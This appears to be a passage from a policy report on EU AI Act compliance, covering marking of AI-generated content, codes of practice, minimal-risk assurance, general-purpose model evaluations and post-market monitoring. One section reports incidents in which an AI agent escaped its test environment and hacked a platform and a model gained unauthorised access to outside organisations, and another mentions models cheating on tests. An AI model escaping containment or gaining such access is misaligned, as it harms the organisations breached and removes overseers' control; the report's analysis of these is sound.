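| Reliable | It is accurate in normal conditions, across all the types of content the system produces | Count missed detections in unaltered outputs and false alarms in other content |
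| Robust | It stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | Repeat the count after cropping, compression, screenshots and attempts to remove the mark |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different providers' systems and techniques | Check whether other companies' detectors can read the mark, and the reverse |

Interoperability is probably the requirement furthest from being met. If every provider has its own detector, a journalist checking a suspicious picture must try them one after another. The Commission wants providers to use public industry standards that anyone can build into a detector. For watermarks, where such standards may not exist yet, it lets providers use their own detectors for now if they work with other providers' detectors. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes partnerships between Google, which developed the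 SynthID watermark, and companies including OpenAI, Apple and ElevenLabs. Google is also adopting C2PA, an industry standard for metadata about a file's origin.

The Commission treats "technically feasible" as an objective test, so a start-up cannot excuse missing marks by saying it has no watermarking expert. Costs can still matter where marking would bring little benefit. A car's navigation system may use metadata alone if its output cannot leave the vehicle. Strictly technical output that stays within a limited group of staff may need no mark. Article 50(2) does not list this second exemption. The Commission derives it from the principle of proportionality, so a company that relies on it risks a court disagreeing.

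### Why false alarms matter

Suppose a news agency checks 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 come from a particular image generator and people made the rest. The generator's detector finds 95% of its own pictures, or 950. The value of an alarm then depends mostly on how often the detector wrongly flags human work:

| False alarm rate | AI pictures flagged | Human-made pictures flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
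|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 10 | 99% |

If 1% of images are AI-generated, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will be wrong in more than half of its alarms, flagging photographs taken by people. Raising the detection rate to 99% would hardly help, because 50% of the alarms would still be wrong. When most content is human-made, reducing the false alarm rate matters far more than raising the detection rate.

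Confirming a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks of human-made pictures without a single false alarm, the same number as for face identification. The pictures should resemble those that users will check, including heavily edited photographs and digital art. They should preferably date from before image generators became common, because some later "human" pictures may be AI-generated.

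A picture may be AI-generated even if the detector finds no mark. The detector in this example misses 50 of the generator's own pictures, and it may miss everything from generators whose marks it cannot read. Its message should therefore be "no mark found", never "made by a human".

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). It has one section for providers, on marking and detection, and one for deployers, on labelling. It does not cover the notices required for chatbots and emotion recognition systems.

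According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the code states that no single technique can yet meet all four requirements for content that might spread online. Providers that sign it must therefore put at least two layers of marking on most content. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists digitally signed metadata as part of this approach. An imperceptible watermark is the natural second layer.

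Combining metadata with a watermark helps most against accidental loss. If metadata survives 40% of uploads and a watermark survives 90%, and the two fail independently, at least one will remain in 94% of uploads. Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin will attack both, so the provider also has to test them together against deliberate removal. The code requires providers to forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata, as the media standards body IPTC (2026) notes, but people trying to hide a picture's origin are less likely to obey than honest users.

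The Portuguese law firm PLMJ describes two further commitments. Providers must keep a documented compliance process, in proportion to their size, and offer a detection tool that is normally free. The compliance documentation is the nearest equivalent to a technical file for marking, though it describes the provider's measures only in general terms.

According to PLMJ, providers must show reliability through low error rates on varied samples of both their own and other people's content. Testing on other people's content is right because it is the only way to find false alarms. But "low" is vague. A provider could consider 1% low, although that rate would make the detector nearly useless to the news agency. The code judges effectiveness by whether people can access and understand the results, and sets no figure for it.

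The code also restricts weaker detectors, such as those for watermarks in free-form text, to specialists. This should prevent some harm, such as a teacher accusing a student because of a false alarm. But an ordinary reader may then be unable to check a suspicious article, even though the Commission's guidelines require providers to make detection available to the people exposed to the content.

### What following the code proves

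According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view the next day. Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers and deployers only if it had found the code inadequate.

A finding of adequacy does not give the code the legal force of a harmonised standard. In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider can use its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but an authority that finds the provider's watermark too weak does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity.

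Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission plans to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they carry out the code's measures, and authorities may take those measures into account when setting fines. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission expects them to compare those methods with the code and to answer more requests for information, so the code is likely to become the benchmark for them too.

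### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Under the Commission's instructions, a signatory must accept every commitment in a section, so it cannot promise metadata and refuse to offer a detector.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code's section for providers. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, which make image generators, are not listed as signatories. They may still comply by other means, so their absence is not evidence of a breach. The number of signatories also overstates how many generators the code covers, because model developers and sellers of marking tools can sign the same section. By signing, a company promises to follow the code, but nobody has to test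 its marks first.

### Do image generators mark their pictures?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. The marking duty did not yet apply, so the study measured voluntary practice, and we cannot infer from it how many companies break the law today. The study may also have missed some watermarks, since outsiders cannot find imperceptible ones without the right detector.

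Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, so tests run before 2 December cannot show that an older system breached it. The extension did not cover the chatbot notice. From August, an older chatbot that also generates images had to tell users it was an AI, but its images could remain unmarked until December.

A new study could now go further than the 2025 study because providers must make detectors available. Researchers could collect several hundred pictures from each generator, run them through the provider's detector, and repeat the test after a screenshot and an upload to a social network. They should also include genuine photographs to measure false alarms, and test apps built on other companies' models, where a mark can disappear between the model and the finished picture.

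## What assurance applies to minimal-risk systems?

The provider of a spam filter can sell it without an assessment, a technical file, an entry in the EU database or a record of why it considers the filter minimal-risk. The minimal-risk category contains whatever the Act's other rules leave out, so it includes both harmless office tools and software that can cost people a lot of money.

Under Article 2(12), as given in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act does not apply to the filter if its provider releases it under a free and open-source licence. For other systems, the only general duty concerns the people who work with them.

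A provider without a technical file may still have to produce documents later if a customer turns its tool into a high-risk system, because the duty to help that customer can apply to it too. The Omnibus set the same maximum fines for breaching this duty as for breaching Article 50, so a provider that does not want to document its product for other people's purposes should rule out such changes from the start.

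### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers in every risk category. Until July 2026, it required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. They must now only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them, and do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that a stringent duty did not suit every type of company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

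Under the amendment, an authority can no longer ask whether a company's employees knew enough, only what the company did to help them learn. Those measures must still take account of what employees already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. An insurer would find it hard to defend showing the same half-hour video to a receptionist who uses a spam filter and an analyst who sets premiums.

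Article 4 does not require any records, but a list of who took which training, and why it suited their work, would be enough for most companies. The list would not show whether employees understood the training. To check whether it worked, a company could show them twenty outputs, five of them wrong, and count how many of the errors they catch.

### Voluntary codes of conduct

The AI Office and member states must encourage or facilitate two kinds of code of conduct, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95* page. Under the first, providers of systems that are not high-risk voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality or human oversight. The reason given in Recital 165, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its *Chapter X* page, is that this may increase the uptake of trustworthy AI.

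The second kind of code is open to all AI systems and covers subjects such as energy use, accessibility for disabled people and the diversity of development teams. These codes should have clear objectives and performance indicators. A promise that blind users can complete 95% of tasks with a screen reader would meet that description, unlike a general statement such as "We care about accessibility".

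A single company can write its own code of conduct, with or without outside help. Article 95 does not require anyone to approve the code, check whether the company follows it or publish the results. The code's value therefore depends on the indicators in it and the company's willingness to report them.

As of December 2026, no company or association appears to have adopted a code under Article 95. A single company's code could easily go unnoticed, because the Act does not create a register of these codes. The codes of practice on AI-generated content and general-purpose models are based on other articles. The Commission must evaluate the effect of the voluntary Article 95 codes by 2 August 2028, according to its *Article 112* page, though there may be few codes to evaluate.

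### Certificates, test reports and buyers' demands

Companies that want outside proof of good practice mostly use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard. An auditor first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for all firms that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI, including what their auditors must know. National accreditation bodies check firms against these standards. Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, so a buyer should find out who accredited the certifier and for which standard.

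The certificate shows that the company has assigned responsibilities, has a procedure for assessing the risks and effects of its AI, and followed that procedure in the cases the auditor examined. It does not measure how often a particular product is wrong. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because customers could take it as proof that the product itself had passed.

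Each certificate has a scope, which may not include the product's development. For example, a company can certify its research department in one city while another office builds the product. Auditors also work from samples. If a company has 40 AI systems, three of them badly tested, and the auditor picks five at random, there is a 66% chance that the sample will include none of the three.

A test report gives more information about the product, provided that it identifies the version, the data and the measure of success. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, shows that a laboratory can perform a given test competently, but not that the test was the right one. For example, a report that a spam filter caught 99.9% of spam is of little use if nobody counted the genuine messages the filter blocked.

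Buyers can also demand by contract what the Act does not require. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025, include a light version for systems that are not high-risk. A ministry or a large bank can insist on such terms, but a small shop will usually have to accept the vendor's. The contract protects only the buyer. A landlord who buys software to screen tenants may care how well it predicts unpaid rent but not how many reliable tenants it rejects.

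### Evidence under other EU laws

The AI Act leaves data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in force. These laws apply to minimal-risk systems too, and some require more evidence than the Act does.

| Law | When it matters | Evidence | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35 | Processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people | Data protection impact assessment | Data protection authority |
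| General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988 | Consumer products, where no more specific safety law applies | Risk analysis and technical documentation, kept for ten years | Market surveillance authority |
| Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 | A plausible claim for injury, damaged property or lost private data | Relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds | The claimant, through a court |

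The impact assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. The GDPR makes whoever decides why and how to use the data responsible for the assessment, usually the deployer rather than the software vendor. The deployer does not have to publish the assessment.

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024, and recital 166 of the AI Act calls it a "safety net" for products whose AI is not high-risk. Manufacturers must consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. The regulation suits physical products, such as robot vacuum cleaners, better than online services, and it covers only risks to health and safety.

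The liability directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product. Once an injured person has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this.

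The disclosure rule covers only existing evidence, so it does not require anyone to test a product or keep the results. It still gives companies a reason to do both, because a manufacturer without test results will find it hard to answer a plausible claim. Compensation under the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, which matters for the second example below.

### Example: a spam filter

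Suppose a company receives 20,000 genuine emails a month and its spam filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 20 messages. One of these might be a large order. Employees can find the messages in the spam folder, move them back and complain to the vendor. If the filter keeps making mistakes, the company can measure the error rate itself and buy another product.

The company should tell its staff to check the folder, which would probably satisfy Article 4 for this tool. The filter processes personal data, so the GDPR applies, but ordinary filtering will rarely pose the high risk that calls for an impact assessment. A technical file would add almost nothing, since the people who suffer from the errors can mostly see and correct them.

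An employer's spam filter might block emails from job applicants who use a foreign mail service. Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications, but the vendor intended this one to stop spam, so it stays minimal-risk. The blocked applicants still lose their chance at the job, and they cannot check the spam folder as the employer can.

### Example: pricing car insurance

Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it does not mention car insurance. Respondents to a public consultation pointed this out, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list. They also raised home insurance, tenant screening and debt-collection software.

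An insurer's pricing tool might charge drivers in one district €120 a year more than drivers with the same record elsewhere. If 50,000 customers are affected, together they pay an extra €6 million a year. Claims in the district may justify part of the difference, or the tool may have learned to use addresses as a proxy for ethnic origin. Customers who see only their own price cannot tell which explanation is right.

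The AI Act requires the insurer only to support its analysts' AI literacy. Product safety law does not help because nobody is hurt, and the liability directive does not cover an inflated premium. The GDPR probably requires an impact assessment, since the tool evaluates people systematically and the result affects them significantly, but customers have no right to read it. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the insurer only after a customer has presented facts that suggest discrimination, which would usually require knowing what other people pay.

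Insurance supervisors can fill part of this gap. In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, issued an opinion on how insurers should govern AI that is not high-risk, including the records they should keep. A telecoms company that uses AI to decide which debtors to pursue has no comparable supervisor for that task.

### How the Commission can extend Annex III

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, without new legislation, if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission weighs eleven criteria, including how many people the system could harm, whether they can avoid it, how reversible the result is and what protection other laws give. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not reduce overall protection.

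There is a reasonable case for adding car insurance to the Act's high-risk list. It arguably belongs to the area of essential services, and the law requires drivers to have it. The case against adding it is that an insurer can refund an unfair premium and supervisors already have powers over insurers. Therapy chatbots are harder to add because most of them fit none of the list's eight areas. Adding a new area would require an amendment to the Act itself, and the Commission does not have to report on the need for one until August 2028.

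The Article 7 power may not be usable yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the article starts to apply to Annex III systems, because the Omnibus postponed the whole section that contains it. If that is right, a dangerous new use that appears in 2026 can't be added to Annex III until then, however strong the evidence.

### Is the light treatment justified?

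There is a strong case for not requiring an assurance file for minimal-risk systems. Most AI systems do nothing that could seriously harm anyone, and a file for each would cost small companies money and overwhelm inspectors with paperwork. Other laws still apply, and the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III if it turns out to be dangerous. Many member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change Annex III, mainly because its rules did not apply yet.

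The evidence for such a move is weak. Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026) that the Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review. The Commission finished the review in May 2026. Its consultation drew 547 responses, and around 20% of respondents proposed additions or questioned the list's areas. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

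It also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database that the OECD compiles largely from news reports. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380, fell within the areas of Annex III. The Commission admits that the database is incomplete and partly unverified. The larger problem is that the news covers conspicuous harms, such as political deepfakes, more readily than harms the victims may never discover, such as 50,000 drivers each paying €120 too much.

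The review nevertheless treats a lack of known incidents as a reason to leave some uses off the list. One member state proposed adding systems that help authorities decide on driving and firearms licences, but the Commission found "scant evidence" for the proposal. Two months later, in recital 9 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council used tools that assess permit and licence applications as their example of harmful bias outside the high-risk category.

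Researchers could supply some of the missing evidence without any new duty on providers, for example by requesting 1,000 pairs of insurance quotes for drivers who differ only in their address or surname and comparing the prices. Article 7 lets the Commission take reports of such tests into account. The method would not work for tenant screening and debt collection, where only the business customer can use the software. For those, the law would have to require a record from providers whose products work within an Annex III area but have no listed use. The record might be a page on what the system decides and how often it is wrong. Providers of other minimal-risk products, such as spam filters, would remain exempt.

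## How are the general-purpose models beneath these systems checked?

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems. Because one model can support thousands of products, the Act regulates these models in Chapter V, separately from the four risk categories. A model's developer has the same duties whether those systems filter spam or rank job applicants. A chatbot's provider may only have to tell users that the chatbot is AI, even when the developer of the underlying model must test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

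These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Two levels of duty

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request.
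2. Give information about the model to companies that build systems on it.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its developer also publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory.

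This exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, for example to public health or security, that come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 further requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

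### The computing threshold

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this higher level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would raise the total to about 1.8 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

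The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 experts, appointed in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

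Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training ends, but it measures danger only indirectly. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for model developers, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it and explore tests based on capabilities. Simply raising the threshold could exclude dangerous models, because better training methods could let a smaller model acquire the same dangerous skills.

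### What the code of practice asks for

Providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

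The provider first writes a framework for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards needed at each level. The provider may continue only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin, but it sets the levels and the margin itself.

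By the time it releases the model, the provider gives the AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to reliably detect rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 2% of its test runs, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it in five samples, and the Office would need about 150 for a 95% chance.

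A provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report with the main justification without delay. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete test results.

**External evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The provider can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already completed the process, or a suitable one released before the code was published. The provider can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

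The second exception is reasonable while the field is young, but it gives providers little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and that it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July. Clear criteria would make it harder for a provider to claim that no suitable evaluator exists.

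For internal risk assurance, someone in the company, such as the head of internal audit, must tell the board or another independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate. This role is separate from managing the risks, which is the job of executives such as the head of research. In a smaller company, the board's supervisory members can review the risk management themselves. Outside assurance is required only "as appropriate". The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that internal assurance was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification, and offers a checklist for it.

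Signatories also have a deadline for reporting a serious incident once they learn that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

### How this differs from conformity assessment

| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider assesses | Compliance with Articles 8 to 15 for an intended purpose | Large-scale risks across many possible uses |
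| Who sets the pass mark | Mostly the provider | The provider |
| Outside testing | By a notified body, for some biometric systems and products | By independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Who receives the evidence | A notified body where one is involved; authorities on request | The AI Office, normally by release |
| Formal result | Declaration of conformity and CE mark, sometimes a certificate | None |
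| Approval by a public authority before release | Generally none | None |

The model developer gets no certificate to show its customers, and an external evaluator cannot block a release. A critical evaluation goes into the model report if confidentiality allows, and the developer decides how to respond. The model rules are stricter in one respect, because the AI Office receives a model report without having to ask, while the file for a self-assessed CV tool may stay with its provider until an inspector requests it.

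### The AI Office's powers

Under Article 92, the Commission can itself evaluate a model, either because the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the parameters and the computers that run the model, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal which tests the evaluators run. These powers are much stronger than those of a notified body, which can examine the model in a high-risk system only as a last resort.

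The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and must consider whether they had a contract with the provider or a competitor in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers do not have to wait for this evaluation before releasing a model.

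Staffing will limit how often the AI Office uses these powers. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The people who led the code's safety drafting had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

#### First use

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who writes as a representative of model providers.

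These questions became more urgent over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a recall.

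Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considers the Act adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

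The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. It is weaker if the model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before that point. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but an agent that breaks out of a closed test does not fit that term well, because the Act defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The code also covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The Commission can still ask how a company contains the models it tests, since the answer bears on the safety of those it already sells.

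### Building a CV ranker on someone else's model

If the company with the CV-ranking tool buys access to a model with systemic risk, it can expect to receive the information listed in Annex XII, in addition to the help that its contract with the supplier must provide. This information covers the model's intended tasks, the supplier's rules on use, the size and format of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

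| Question | Where the company can find the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the supplier allow use in recruitment? | The supplier's documentation |
| What kinds of data did the supplier train the model on? | The supplier's documentation, in general terms |
| Could the model help with a cyberattack? | A published summary, if there is one; the AI Office has the full report |
| Does the tool reject more qualified women than men? | The company's own test |
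| Can hidden text in a CV raise its score? | The company's own test |
| Do the rankings change with a new model version? | The company's own test, repeated for each version |

The company will rarely be able to answer the last three questions from the supplier's safety evaluations. The code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, so the supplier may have looked for it, but bias is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Even a good general bias test would not include the company's prompts, its scoring rules or its customers' vacancies, so the company still has to run every test its own technical file needs.

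If the supplier withholds information, the company can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for businesses in this position. A company that chooses an exempt open-source model has no right to this documentation under Article 53.

The company might also train the model further on past applications. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it would become the provider of a modified model if this training used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. One pass over a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each would use a billion tokens, or about one 15,000th of the original computation for a model first trained on 15 trillion tokens, so an ordinary recruitment company will almost never reach the limit. The company remains the provider of a high-risk system whether or not it reaches the limit.

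### When does a general assistant become high-risk?

The CV ranker has a clear purpose, but a general assistant can both draft a birthday speech and compare job applicants. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a broadly marketed assistant would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

Providers argue that the high-risk duties should begin when a business sets up a general-purpose assistant for a particular high-risk use, because only then does anyone know what to measure. The rules require tests suited to an intended purpose, and a general-purpose assistant has no single measure of accuracy. Annex III lists about 25 uses, and the EU has 24 official languages, so testing every combination would take about 600 sets of tests.

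The case for starting earlier is that the business may be unable to do the checks. A bakery with ten employees cannot assemble hundreds of past applications to test for bias, and cannot change the model if it finds bias. The assistant's provider can do both, and may also know from its usage data that thousands of employers rank applicants with its product.

A provider can easily avoid this dispute by putting an exclusion in its terms, but the exclusion should carry more weight if the product enforces it. Testers could send the assistant 100 plain requests to rank applicants. If it complies with 95 of them, the exclusion is mostly unenforced. A court might still accept the exclusion, because intended purpose depends on the provider's own materials. Strict refusals could also turn away a jobseeker who wants to compare two drafts of their own CV.

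Agents make the question harder because they choose their own steps. Suppose the bakery's manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent writes the advertisement, reads 80 applications and invites five people to interview. The manager never asked for a ranking. If that one instruction changed the agent's intended purpose, the bakery became the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and must prepare a technical file and complete a conformity assessment for a single vacancy. If it did not, and the agent's provider had excluded recruitment, nobody has to show that the filtering was fair, even though the 75 rejected applicants went through the same kind of selection as applicants rejected by a specialist CV tool.

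The model's safety evaluations do not close this gap. The code requires testers to give a model the tools it is likely to have in use, so they may well examine how an agent behaves over many steps. But the testers are looking for large-scale harm, and an agent could pass all their tests and still favour applicants without career breaks. Since the first reading places too great a burden on the bakery and the second leaves the applicants unprotected, it would be better to require the agent's provider either to test recruitment as a use or to build the agent to stop and hand the selection to a person.

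## Who checks systems once they are on the market?

The companies that make and use a high-risk system do most of the checking. The provider monitors the system after release, and the deployer supervises its use. Authorities rely heavily on these companies' reports and on complaints from the public.

The rules on monitoring, incidents and complaints formally took effect with most of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports), but they will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027. Even then, the grace period for older systems will exempt many tools. A recruitment tool first sold in 2026 could stay in use for years without a monitoring plan or any incident reports.

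### Monitoring by the provider

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still meets Articles 8 to 15. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file. Providers do not have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces, so the provider of a police system may learn little about the system's errors.

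The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template because the European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance and template are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems, so a careful provider will write its plan without waiting for them.

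Suppose each customer of the CV tool sees ten qualified women and ten qualified men a year. Reliably detecting a gap of 6 percentage points between their wrongful rejection rates takes about 550 qualified applicants of each sex. No single customer would have enough data, but the provider could detect the gap by combining a year's data from 55 customers.

The provider would first have to find out which of the rejected applicants were qualified, and recruiters rarely look again at people the tool ranked low. A good monitoring plan would ask recruiters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking. Article 72 does not require customers to do this, so the provider would have to require it in the contract or the instructions for use.

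### Reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for reporting such an incident to the authority in the country where it happened.

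| Incident | Report due, at the latest |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware of it |
| "Widespread infringement", such as the same unlawful practice in three member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the system, but it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, since the device laws already cover injuries.

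Discrimination is harder to recognise as a serious incident than an injury is. The CV tool causes a serious incident only if it leads to a breach of equality law, and its provider can argue that a gap in the figures does not prove a breach. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for a "serious" incident as vague. The classification also affects the reporting deadline, because a discriminatory tool used in three countries could count as a widespread infringement, which would give its provider two days to report instead of fifteen.

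The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. For a tool like this one, the warning will come only if the provider combines its customers' data and looks for such patterns.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, an employer that uses the CV tool must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also sets out whom deployers must inform:

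- Employers tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system in the workplace.
- Deployers tell people, including job applicants, when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.
- A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, stops using it and tells the provider or distributor and the authority.
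- After a serious incident, the deployer immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

A public authority may not use a system that should be in the EU database but is not. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They must request it within 48 hours.

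Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions do not mention error rates, an employer can appoint a trained recruiter and keep the logs without ever counting whom the tool rejects.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

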